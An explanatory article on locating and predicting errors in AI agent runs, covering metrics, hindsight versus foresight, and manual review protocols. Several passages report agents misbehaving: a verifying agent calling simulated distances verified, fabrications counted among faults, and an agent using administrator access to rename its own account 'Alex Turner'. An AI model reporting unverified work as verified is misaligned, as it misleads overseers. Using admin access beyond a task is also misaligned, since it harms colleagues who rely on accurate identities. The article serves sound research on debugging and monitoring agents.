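# Locating errors in AI agent trajectories after the fact and predicting them in advance

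## Agent runs, errors and what a reviewer can see

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Agents often fail, and when a task takes dozens of steps, knowing that the agent failed gives little idea of where it went wrong. Failure attribution is identifying the step that caused a run to fail, and the agent responsible if several worked together. Failure prediction is estimating whether a run will fail, based on the task or the steps taken so far. Developers use attribution to repair their systems. Reliable prediction would let them stop a run before it wastes money or deletes something.

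A reviewer who reads a finished run can usually say more about its failure than anyone could have said halfway through. How much more depends on what the reviewer can see and on what counts as an error, and definitions of an error differ.

### The parts of a run

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at one task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into steps, each with a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), an action (such as a command or a click) and an observation (what the environment returns). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) counts four kinds of information per step, because it separates the action the agent proposes from the action that takes place. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools,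 records its steps and scores its result. Runs in the first paper's collection average 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal work and 10 for bioinformatics analysis, and the longest reach 200.

A prefix is the part of a run up to and including a given step. The agent chooses each step using only the task and the prefix that ends at the previous step. For example, it chooses step 8 from the task and steps 1 to 7.

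The outcome of a finished run is whether it met the task's success test. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function Ω that takes a completed run and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A prefix has no outcome yet. The agent's closing message is not enough to establish the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its run by announcing a booking, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Because model outputs are partly random, the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single failure may reflect luck as much as ability.

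The log of a run may omit some of what the agent saw. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on 273 web runs whose logs include the agent's text and the feedback on its actions but no screenshots, so a reviewer cannot see the pages the agent was working on.

### The rainfall run

In a constructed example, an agent must report a city's average monthly rainfall for 2025, and its run takes 12 steps. At step 4 it downloads the weather service's file for 2024. At step 9 it prints the top of the table, where the header shows "2024", but it does not detect the mismatch. At step 12 it reports the wrong figure.

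The error originates at step 4. At step 9 the agent missed a chance to catch it, when the evidence was on the screen and it could still have gone back for the right file. The symptom, a wrong figure, appears at step 12, but only someone who knows the right figure can recognize it. The agent may have done the steps in between (opening the file, tidying the columns, taking the mean) competently, but on the wrong data.

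Real runs can follow a similar pattern. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators checked and corrected them. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that there was no repository. Across the failed runs, the error that settled the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first observable sign of trouble at around step 16.

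Some runs never produce an error message. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the final step looked correct on its own. They also used language models to sort mistakes into new ones and ones that followed from an earlier mistake. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A reviewer who starts from the end and stops at the first thing that looks wrong will therefore often find a mistake that followed from an earlier one.

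### Mistakes that come to nothing

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problem at a step and "failure" for a run that ends badly. The distinction matters because many errors never lead to failure. Of the 610 successful runs in their collection, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. The rainfall agent would also have recovered if it had read the header at step 9 and fetched the 2025 file.

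Estimates of how often agents recover from errors vary a good deal depending on who is counting. Duan and colleagues labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, a little over half. The median recovery took two steps on desktop and browser tasks from one benchmark and three on web tasks from another. In 172 of the 725 cases, the annotators could find no point at which the agent recognised the error; the problem went away as the agent carried on. Recovery rates ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

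Rahman and colleagues report a much lower figure, with agents recovering after their first mistake in 30.5% of runs. The gap is partly due to different definitions of recovery. Rahman and colleagues counted a recovery only when the agent went on to solve the task, whereas Duan and colleagues counted any error whose local effect disappeared, even if the run later failed for another reason. The 71% from Zhao and colleagues is also less encouraging than it looks because it covers only successful runs. If all 1,184 of their failed runs contained an error, then about 433 of the roughly 1,617 runs with errors succeeded, or 27%, which is close to the 30.5% from Rahman and colleagues.

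Feedback from the environment seems to matter more for recovery than whether the agent notices its own error. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their error but solved the task only 19% of the time. The rainfall agent is at a disadvantage because no test fails if it averages the wrong year.

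*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether language models can recover from an agent's error. In 129 cases, the researchers restored the environment to its state just after the error and had a model carry on from there. Without help, the best of 12 models completed 16% of recoveries. The cases are not representative of everyday errors, because the selection kept only errors that still left something to repair. For 15 of them no fix existed, and for another 57 the researchers could not establish whether one did. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to admit the error. Much of this literature calls a mistake "harmless" if it did not lower the score, but a run can pass without repairing the error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's test, and 40 of those left the original error in place, including cases where a duplicate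 payment still stood.

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision, rather than merely looking at something. The decision must also take the task off any path to a solution and be wrong on the evidence available at the time. Suppose the weather service had put the 2024 data behind a link marked "2025". Step 4 would not count as a mistake under this rule, because the label supported the agent's choice. The first mistake would be the agent's failure to act on the header at step 9.

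### The decisive error

A failed run may contain several errors, some of them already repaired, so attribution needs a rule for picking one. The usual choice is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition and presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from multi-agent systems.

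Their notation runs the opposite way from Ω. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust what follows to fit. Then:

Δ(t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

Δ(t) = 0 otherwise

The decisive error is at the earliest step t for which Δ(t) = 1. In a multi-agent system, the indicator Δ also has an index for the agent, but only one agent acts at a time, so the step determines the agent.

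In the rainfall run, Δ(4) = 1 because the same work would have given the right answer with the 2025 file. Δ(9) = 1 too, because an agent that read the header there could have downloaded the right file and finished correctly. The rule selects the earlier of these steps, so it picks step 4, where the error began, rather than step 9, where the agent missed a chance to fix it. Now suppose the agent had also picked the wrong weather station at step 2 and switched to the right one at step 3. Step 2 would then be the first mistake, but correcting it would leave the wrong year in place and the run would still fail, provided the correction does not extend to step 4. How far it should extend is one of several difficulties in trying out the correction.

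The decisive error is not always the point of no return, the step after which the agent almost never recovers without help. The rainfall agent could still have recovered at step 9. Some failures have no decisive error, and Rahman and colleagues estimate that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point. The labels in Who&When are human judgements about what a correction would have done. Three experts, looking for the error that the formula describes, read the logs and decided which mistake had made each run fail.

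### What a reviewer may have

Reviewers differ in how much of the run they get to see, and in whether they know how it ended. For the error at step 4 of the rainfall run, the possibilities are these:

| The reviewer has | In the rainfall run | The reviewer is |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | The request for 2025 rainfall | Predicting |
| The prefix before the step | Steps 1–3 | Predicting |
| The prefix including the step | Steps 1–4 | Noticing |
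| The whole run without the outcome | Steps 1–12, with no word on whether the figure is right | Looking back |
| The whole run with the outcome or a reference answer | Steps 1–12, plus the verdict "wrong" or the correct figure | Looking back |
| The ability to re-run | Steps 1–3 restored, the 2025 file supplied at step 4, and the agent left to continue | Looking back, with an experiment |

Predicting an error means saying something about it before it happens. A reviewer who has seen only the task might guess that the agent will mix up the years. Steps 1 to 3 might strengthen that guess if the agent has opened a list of yearly files without mentioning which one it wants. Once step 4 is visible, the error has already happened, and the reviewer's job is to notice it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe an auditor that does this job after every step, using only the prefix. It either lets the run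 continue or raises an alarm and names a step. Their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "early failure prediction", but an alarm at the step where the agent goes wrong notices the error rather than predicting it.

Predicting failure is easier to confuse with predicting the error when a monitor sees a longer prefix of the run. A monitor that reads steps 1 to 8 and estimates a 90% risk of failure has forecast the outcome. It has not forecast the error, which occurred four steps earlier and which the monitor may have detected.

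Reviewers looking back at a run can also have different amounts of information. Without the outcome, a reviewer must first decide whether anything went wrong, and the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built tests this by mixing sound runs with failed ones. A reviewer who knows that the run failed can skip this step. One who also has the reference answer, such as the true 2025 figure, can see how far off the report is and start looking for a reason. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested their judges (language models asked to assess a run) with and without the reference answer. Even when the judges don't get the answer, the instructions for judging a whole log at once mention a wrong solution, which reveals that there is an error to find.

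Knowledge of the task matters at every level. A reviewer who doesn't know that the request was for 2025 has no reason to object to a "2024" header in the rainfall run. Zhao and colleagues varied this knowledge in a monitor that reads a prefix of a run without seeing the outcome. They gave it either the task's name alone or the name and the core requirements.

Re-running the agent lets a reviewer test whether a suspected error changed the outcome, which reading the trajectory can't do. If the reviewer supplies the right file at step 4 and the agent then reports the right figure, that change is evidence that the error at step 4 mattered. But outcomes also vary by chance between runs, so one such change is weaker evidence than it seems.

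### Step accuracy and AUROC

Step accuracy, the standard measure for locating errors, is the share of failed runs in which the named step matches the labelled one. Suppose five failed runs have their labelled errors at steps 4, 7, 2, 9 and 5, and a judge names steps 4, 8, 2, 3 and 5. Three match, so step accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Some studies also report a version that tolerates small misses. If the judge can be off by one step in either direction, the second run also counts as a match and the score rises to 80%.

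The exact version gives no credit for near misses. In the rainfall run, a judge that names step 9 scores zero, the same as one that names step 1, although the first answer would let a developer find the wrong file within a minute. The same score can also be poor on short runs and respectable on long ones, because a random guess is right about 8% of the time in a 12-step run and 1% of the time in a 100-step run.

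The common measure for failure predictions is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two failed runs have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three successful runs have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives six pairs to compare. The failed run at 0.8 scores higher than all three successful runs, which adds 3. The failed run at 0.4 scores higher than one successful run and ties with another, which adds 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

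The score can come from any point in a run, and the choice affects the result. *Last Step Matters* (2026), for instance, computes AUROC from an agent's confidence just before its last change of path and again five steps after that change.

A good AUROC does not show that the predictor detected anything in the run itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that when researchers pool runs of many tasks, the score also reflects how hard each task is and how near each run is to its end. A predictor that gives every attempt at a hard task the same high risk, and every attempt at an easy task the same low risk, can rank failures above successes fairly well without reading any of the steps. Within-task AUROC removes the effect of task difficulty by comparing only runs of the same task by the same agent. If an agent tries the rainfall task ten times and fails three times,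 there are 21 pairs of one failure and one success to compare. The difficulty-only predictor ties on all of them and scores 0.5.

Step accuracy and AUROC are on different scales, so an AUROC that is numerically higher than a step accuracy doesn't show that predicting errors is easier than locating them. On 12-step runs, a step accuracy of 30% is well above chance, while an AUROC of 0.55 is barely above it.

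## Why a finished run reveals more than an unfinished one

In the rainfall run, the header that exposes the mistake at step 4 does not appear until step 9, so only someone who has read that far can use it to judge step 4. Most of the advantage of hindsight comes from later evidence of this kind. A reviewer of a finished run also chooses from a fixed list of steps, usually knows that something went wrong, and does not have to predict future events.

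### Later steps expose earlier mistakes

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models as both actors and judges in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. As actors, the models chose an agent's next action. As judges, they read recorded runs and scored from 0 to 1 whether an action had helped achieve the goal. The judges saw either the prefix or the whole run, with the outcome labels hidden in both cases.

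The actors did badly when one part of a task had to come before another. If the task was to put a heated mug on a table, they often put the mug there without heating it first. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and scores instead of text, completed 71% of tasks whose two parts could come in either order, but only 15% of tasks in which the order mattered.

JEV made much the same mistake when scoring prefixes. In one run the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Given only the prefix, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Adding the environment's immediate response made both scores slightly worse. Given the whole run, JEV lowered the placement to 0.60 and raised opening the microwave to 0.76, and most of that rise came as soon as the input included the agent heating the mug. Across 167 successful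 runs, JEV's mean score for the action at the point of decision rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and the other five models showed the same pattern. These runs were short, at most 30 actions, and crediting useful actions is a different task from finding the error in a failed run.

Failed runs, too, often contain evidence that appears only after the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, nearly all from Who&When. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error was made, so a careful reader of the log up to that point could have used it. In the other 36, it appeared after the error. The split is approximate because a language model annotated the runs and no human annotators repeated the work.

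Later steps can also show that an apparent error was a false alarm. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe such a case from their auditor, in a run about a maths problem. An agent checking the answer got 13 instead of 11 and noted a mismatch. The auditor raised an alarm before the agent redid the algebra one step later and got 11. Even a genuine error may not make a run fail. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 36.9% of successful runs by research agents.

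### A fixed list of steps

A reviewer of the finished rainfall run can look for the error among 12 recorded steps. A forecaster who has read only steps 1 to 3 hasn't seen the other nine. If just three actions were plausible at each of those nine steps, the run could continue in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways. The forecaster can estimate the chance of failure across all of these continuations, but has to choose among them to predict which step will contain the mistake and what it will be.

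Finding the decisive error in a finished run is still hard. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was decisive. A reviewer who picked an error at random would be right about one time in eight.

Knowing how the run continued shortens the list of candidates for the decisive error. Of the 331 errors that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 205, and another 22 never affected anything. In one of the 22, the agent miscounted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count. Excluding both groups leaves about three candidates per run, including the decisive error. Someone reading only the prefix cannot exclude these errors, because the repairs have not happened yet.

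### What knowledge of the failure adds

It is tempting to think that reviewers do well mainly because they know the run failed. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 2% chance at each one of making a fatal error, meaning one from which it will not recover. The chance that the run fails is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Now consider step 17. For the first fatal error to fall there, the agent must get through 16 steps safely and then slip, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁶ × 0.02 ≈ 0.0145, or 1.4%. Once the reviewer learns that the run failed, this becomes:

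0.0145 / 0.636 ≈ 0.023

So learning that the run failed raises the probability of an error at step 17 from 1.4% to 2.3%. The reviewer knows that an error exists but has almost no idea where it is.

Suppose the log later shows a failed test on a piece of code that the agent edited at step 17. This test would fail in 80% of runs if step 17 was the culprit and in 2% of runs if it was not, which makes the failure 40 times likelier under the first assumption. Multiplying the odds by 40 gives:

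Odds before the test: 0.023 / 0.977 ≈ 0.0233

Odds after the test: 0.0233 × 40 ≈ 0.93

Probability: 0.93 / 1.93 ≈ 0.48

The test result raises the probability that the error is at step 17 from 2.3% to about 48%. A reviewer who saw the failed test without knowing how the run ended would still put it at 37%, assuming the test also fails in 2% of successful runs. Most of the increase therefore comes from the evidence in the later steps rather than from knowing the outcome.

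Knowing that a run failed is more informative when failures are rare. If the agent failed only 1% of the time, learning that a 50-step run had failed would multiply the probability that any given step caused the failure by about 100. That probability would still be only about 2%, because any of the 50 steps could have caused it. Knowing the outcome can also mislead, since people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

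Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their judges. They showed JEV the whole run and asked either whether the task would succeed after a given action or whether the action had helped. A run has one outcome, so the question about success has the same answer at every step, and actions that completed part of the task scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when JEV was asked whether the action had helped.

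An agent's final reply may not show that something went wrong during the run. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on runs with faults that leave the agent's reply to the user unchanged. A judge that checked every step distinguished all of these runs from the sound runs they came from. A judge that saw only the reply had no way to do so, because the replies were identical.

The 50-step calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If the same number of fatal errors are concentrated in fewer runs, fewer than 64% of runs will fail. Clustering can also lead a reviewer to the right part of the run but the wrong step, because a failed test that casts suspicion on step 17 will often cast it on the steps that followed. If the test is 40 times more likely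 to fail for an error at step 17, 18 or 19 than for one at any other step, there is a 74% chance that the error is at one of those three steps but only a 25% chance that it is at step 17.

### What has not happened yet

Whether a run fails depends partly on steps the agent has not yet taken. Even a forecaster that knows the 2% error rate per step and detects every fatal error as soon as the agent makes it would be uncertain. After 16 sound steps, with 34 remaining, the chance of failure is still 1 − 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. Nothing in the first 16 steps distinguishes the runs that will fail from those that will succeed.

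Halfway through, at step 25, this forecaster has detected 62% of the runs that will fail. The other 38% look exactly like successes, so it gives them the same score as the successes, and its AUROC is 0.62 + 0.38/2 = 0.81. In this example, no forecaster could get a higher AUROC from the prefix alone. Before the run starts the AUROC is 0.5, and all of the improvement comes from noticing errors that have already happened.

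Real runs are more predictable than this. Tasks differ in difficulty, and agents may show signs of trouble, such as switching approaches, before the outcome is settled. Some mistakes also recur often enough for an agent to learn to expect them. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict a task's pitfalls before starting it. The training target came from a copy of the same model that had read the finished run. Adding this training to a standard reinforcement learning method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three maths benchmarks from 46% to 56%, and its score on ALFWorld from 68% to 71%.

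This suggests that agents can learn some of what hindsight reveals, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured task success, not prediction accuracy, and the copy also had the correct answer to work from.

### A comparison from medical diagnosis

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared foresight with hindsight using the same model on the same medical cases. The main experiment covers 181 written cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. (The appendix identifies the model as DeepSeek V3.2, while the main text names GPT-5.5.)

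In the foresight condition, the model read the patient's initial complaint and requested one piece of information at a time. A program matched each request to the case record and returned at most one fact. In the hindsight condition, the model read every fact in the record, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful ones. A fresh call to the model then made a diagnosis from the initial complaint and the facts chosen so far.

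After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases with the evidence it had requested in advance, against 73.5% with the three facts it had picked in hindsight. It got 78 cases right only in hindsight and 5 only in foresight. For twelve requests, the paper's main table gives 52.5% against 77.3%, a gap of 25 points. However, according to the appendix, the 181-case experiment stopped at six requests, and the figures on a subset of 140 cases were 47.9% against 77.1%, a gap of 29 points.

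In one case, a 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. After six requests, which returned information about the swelling, a tender joint, his blood pressure and an X-ray, the model diagnosed an infection. In hindsight, it picked out two facts, that he had hurt the finger pulling on someone's jersey and that he could not bend the joint nearest the fingertip. With those facts, it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon.

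Part of the gap arises because requests often returned nothing or repeated a known fact, so three requests produced only 2.1 facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight evidence to the same number of facts in each case, accuracy fell to 63.0%, still 30 points ahead. On 120 of the cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% whether the model wrote its requests in free text or chose them from a menu of 103 items, so the wording of the requests was not the main problem.

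The headline gap may be on the high side. Ling kept only cases that the model could solve with all the evidence, which favours the condition where it sees everything before choosing. The matching program was also crude, and in the finger case it returned a blood pressure reading when the model asked for a blood count. When Ling repeated the comparison with four models on 59 cases, the gaps ranged from 8.5 to 23.7 points, and the smallest was not clearly different from zero. DeepSeek V3.2's gap on these cases was 20.3 points, about half its original gap.

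The lack of one important fact also explains only some of the wrong diagnoses. Ling took 114 cases that the model had got wrong after three requests and added the fact ranked first in hindsight. This corrected 19 of them, compared with 6 when the added fact was a control from the same record. The effect was larger in a later experiment on 33 cases, where adding the fact at the same point corrected 39%, compared with 3% for the control.

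The study supports the claim that seeing results makes it much easier to tell which evidence matters. It is weaker evidence about agent errors. Forecasting an agent's failure has the added difficulty that the error does not exist yet, whereas the patient already has the disease when the diagnosing model asks its first question. A reviewer of a failed run must also name one step in a chain where each depends on the last, which is a different skill from ranking facts about a patient. The household experiments by Liu and colleagues are a closer match, although they don't measure error location either.

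### Where the advantage shrinks

Some errors are no easier to detect from the finished run than at the step where they occur. If an agent sends a malformed tool call, the harness returns an error message in the same step, so reading the rest of the run adds little. In the microwave run, the agent looked around twice in a row although nothing had changed. JEV scored the repeat at 0.25 from the prefix and 0.23 from the whole run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes two errors that a classifier found by scoring each step alone, without the task or any other step. In one, an agent substituted a CD for a cellphone, and in the other, an agent declared a book ready to be placed before finding one.

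An agent can overlook visible evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence in 68 failed runs. The agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs, and in 41 they never mentioned it, although it was in their input. An unfinished run may therefore contain enough to expose an error, but only to a reader more attentive than the agent.

Hindsight also helps less when an error leaves no later trace. Wang and colleagues found no contradicting evidence before the failure in 27 of their 95 runs. Such a run is like the 50-step example without the test, where the probability for step 17 stays at 2.3%. If neither the file's name nor its header gave the year in the rainfall run, every later step would look sound, and the reviewer would need to know the true figure or check the weather service's website again to suspect step 4.

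Early errors are especially hard to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing failed coding runs. Depending on the underlying model, the system located 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those around the middle. All the work after an early error may rest on the same flaw, so there is no visible change from good work to bad. When the system named the wrong step, that step came after the actual error 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps.

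How much more a finished run reveals depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found that the median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In the customer service and software runs that Qi and colleagues collected, decisive errors often came in the middle or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information.

Finally, a reviewer may miss the evidence in a long run. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to name the decisive error in failed runs from several benchmarks. They told the models that each run had failed but gave them no reference answer. The table gives the average of the models' scores.

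| Failed runs | Average length in steps | Average step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, automatically assembled teams (Who&When) | 9 | 40% |
| Question answering (AgentDebugBench) | 29 | 30% |
| Customer service (TrajErrBench) | 29 | 46% |
| Question answering, hand-built team (Who&When) | 52 | 18% |
| Online shopping (AgentDebugBench) | 52 | 22% |
| Household tasks (AgentDebugBench) | 60 | 13% |
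| Software engineering (TrajErrBench) | 120 | 14% |

Accuracy mostly falls as runs get longer, but length is not the only factor. The customer service runs have the highest score even though they are three times as long as the shortest runs. Relative to chance, the models do better on long runs. Their 14% accuracy on the 120-step runs is roughly 17 times chance, while their 40% on the 9-step runs is only three to four times chance.

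Longer runs give a reader more text to search and more minor errors to rule out, and some judges do better when they see less of the run. People find long runs harder too. The three annotators who labelled the customer service runs agreed almost perfectly on the decisive step (Fleiss' kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was lower, at 0.67, on the software runs, which were four times as long and full of code.

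## Reviewing a finished run by hand

Many of the labels used to score automatic methods come from people who read whole logs and decided which step had caused the failure. Their annotation guides differ in detail but together suggest an order of work. The reviewer first checks that the record is complete and that the harness did not cause the failure. The reviewer then reads the log forward and marks every mistake, traces back from the wrong result, and chooses the decisive step. Finally, the reviewer writes down the reasons for that choice, and a second person repeats the process.

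### Checking the record and the harness

The reviewer needs a log of both what each agent wrote and what it received, including its instructions, the part of the conversation it could see, and the results from its tools. If the log of the rainfall run held only the agent's own messages, the "2024" header at step 9 would be missing, and a reviewer might look for an arithmetic error instead.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much these gaps matter. They reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs leave out the agents' inputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong in at least 21% of them. They also built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with the inputs included, and had a language model diagnose these runs with different parts of the record removed.

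| What the model could read | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agent outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's improvement of "up to 76%" is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only on language models, so the size of the effect for human reviewers is unknown.

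The reviewer also has to settle what counts as a step, because two reviewers who blame the same event can otherwise record different step numbers. Who&When numbers steps from 0 and splits the choice of the next agent into several steps. As a result, its logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, have far more steps than model calls, which average 28.8 per log.

Next, the reviewer checks whether an agent produced the final answer. While annotating failed Magentic-One runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a request from the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others). The run then stopped, and the experiment's script printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of the whole dataset found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. In 21 of the 25, the human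 label assigns the error to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web. These crashes also distort any score that counts the printed answer as the agents' own.

A crash does not rule out a mistake by the agents, though. Eight of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated had a separate fault in addition to the harness fault. The reviewer should note the crash and then check whether the work was going correctly beforehand.

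### Reading forward and tracing back

The forward reading starts with the task as the agents received it. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error occurred before the work began, mostly because a managing agent had given its team a garbled version of the question or a different one. The team may then have worked competently on the wrong problem.

From there the reviewer goes through the steps in order and marks every mistake, including those that the agent later repaired. The log alone is not enough to judge some mistakes. When an agent failed to find a fact on the web, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' annotators had to visit the websites to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Other mistakes look like successes in the log. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed placeholder text, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that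 then reported success. In another run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

The reviewer uses a backward trace to connect these mistakes to the result, starting from what is wrong at the end and asking what each step relied on. Wang and colleagues describe a run where this helps. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The agent had spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply to a message that it had addressed to Alex but sent to a different colleague. Before that, while logged into the company chat as an administrator, it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner".

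Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. A reviewer who worked backward and stopped too soon would blame the waiting, while one who only read forward might notice that the renamed account was odd but not connect it to the 81 wasted turns.

### Choosing the decisive step

After the two readings, the reviewer has a list of mistakes that the agent never repaired and that led to the wrong result. For each one, the reviewer works out what the agent should have done and whether the run would then have succeeded. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the Alex Turner run, searching the directory would probably have led the agent to the right person, so the decision to rename the account is the natural choice. The misdirected message is also a strong candidate, because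 sending it to the real Alex might have led to success too.

The written guide for Who&When defines the task slightly differently. Annotators first choose an agent, picking the one with the most serious mistake if several went wrong, and then choose one of that agent's steps. Suppose that in a team doing the rainfall task, a search agent downloads the 2024 file at step 4, and an analyst prints the header at step 9 but ignores it. An annotator who thinks ignoring a visible warning is worse than picking the wrong file would choose the analyst and step 9, whereas the formula that Zhang, Yin and colleagues give in the same paper selects step 4.

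The guide also tells annotators to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. This gives every run a label, which is convenient for a benchmark, but some of those runs may have no decisive error. For a developer who wants to repair the system, a reviewer who can answer "no single step" is more useful.

### What to write down

A step number alone is of little use to the person who has to fix the agent. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators add two short texts to every mistake, one saying why the action was wrong and one saying what the agent should have done. The protocol that Wang and colleagues used has 38 fields, and any field that refers to a step must point to a specific place in the log where another reader can check it. They tried a first version on 20 runs and found 14 points where the categories did not fit.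 For instance, that version had no way to record contradicting evidence that was present before the agent made its error.

The written reason matters because one category can cover very different problems. Wang and colleagues applied the common label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The underlying faults were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A developer who saw only the label would try to make the verifier stricter without knowing whether it should check the source of a claim, the state of the environment or the wording of the task.

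For the rainfall run, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wrong result | At step 12 the agent reports a figure for the wrong year |
| Decisive step | Step 4, where the agent downloads the 2024 file |
| Reason | The request was for 2025 |
| Better action | Find and download the 2025 file |
| What the agent knew | The request; check whether the download link showed a year |
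| Rival | Step 9, where the agent prints the "2024" header and carries on |
| Confidence | High that the wrong file caused the wrong figure; medium that step 4 is a better answer than step 9 |

The confidence is split because the file was clearly the problem, but it is less certain which step was the error. If the link gave no year, the agent had less reason to be suspicious at step 4, and the case for step 9 is stronger.

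The second reader should read the log without seeing the first reader's answer. Comparing the two answers then shows whether the readers disagree about what happened, what the agent should have done, or only how to number the steps.

### What a review costs

For Who&When, three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2) on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the logs among the experts, who each flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three then discussed these labels until they agreed, and each checked labels written by another.

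Three experts independently read each of the 289 logs in MP-Bench, a dataset by In and colleagues, and marked every mistake instead of choosing one. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a log from a hand-built system, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes on a log from an automatically assembled team, which averaged 8. The readings took 346 hours in total, or 72 minutes per log. A single reading averaged 24 minutes, close to the figure for Who&When, so most of the extra time came from reading every log three times.

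At these rates, a developer has time to review a few dozen failures properly, but not thousands. Reviewing 1,000 failed runs would take about 450 hours at the Who&When rate and 1,200 at the MP-Bench rate.

### How well reviewers agree

Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their three annotators had discussed anything. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

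α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. TraceElephant's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. If two step labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ 90% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 would correspond to disagreement on 0.36 × 0.90, or about 32%, of runs. If two agent labels drawn at random would differ 70% of the time, an alpha of 0.72 would correspond to disagreement on about 20%.

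These figures are somewhat uncertain. The paper says the runs were divided evenly among the annotators, but does not say how many runs more than one person labelled. The three annotators agreed on every label after discussion, but three other people might have settled on different labels.

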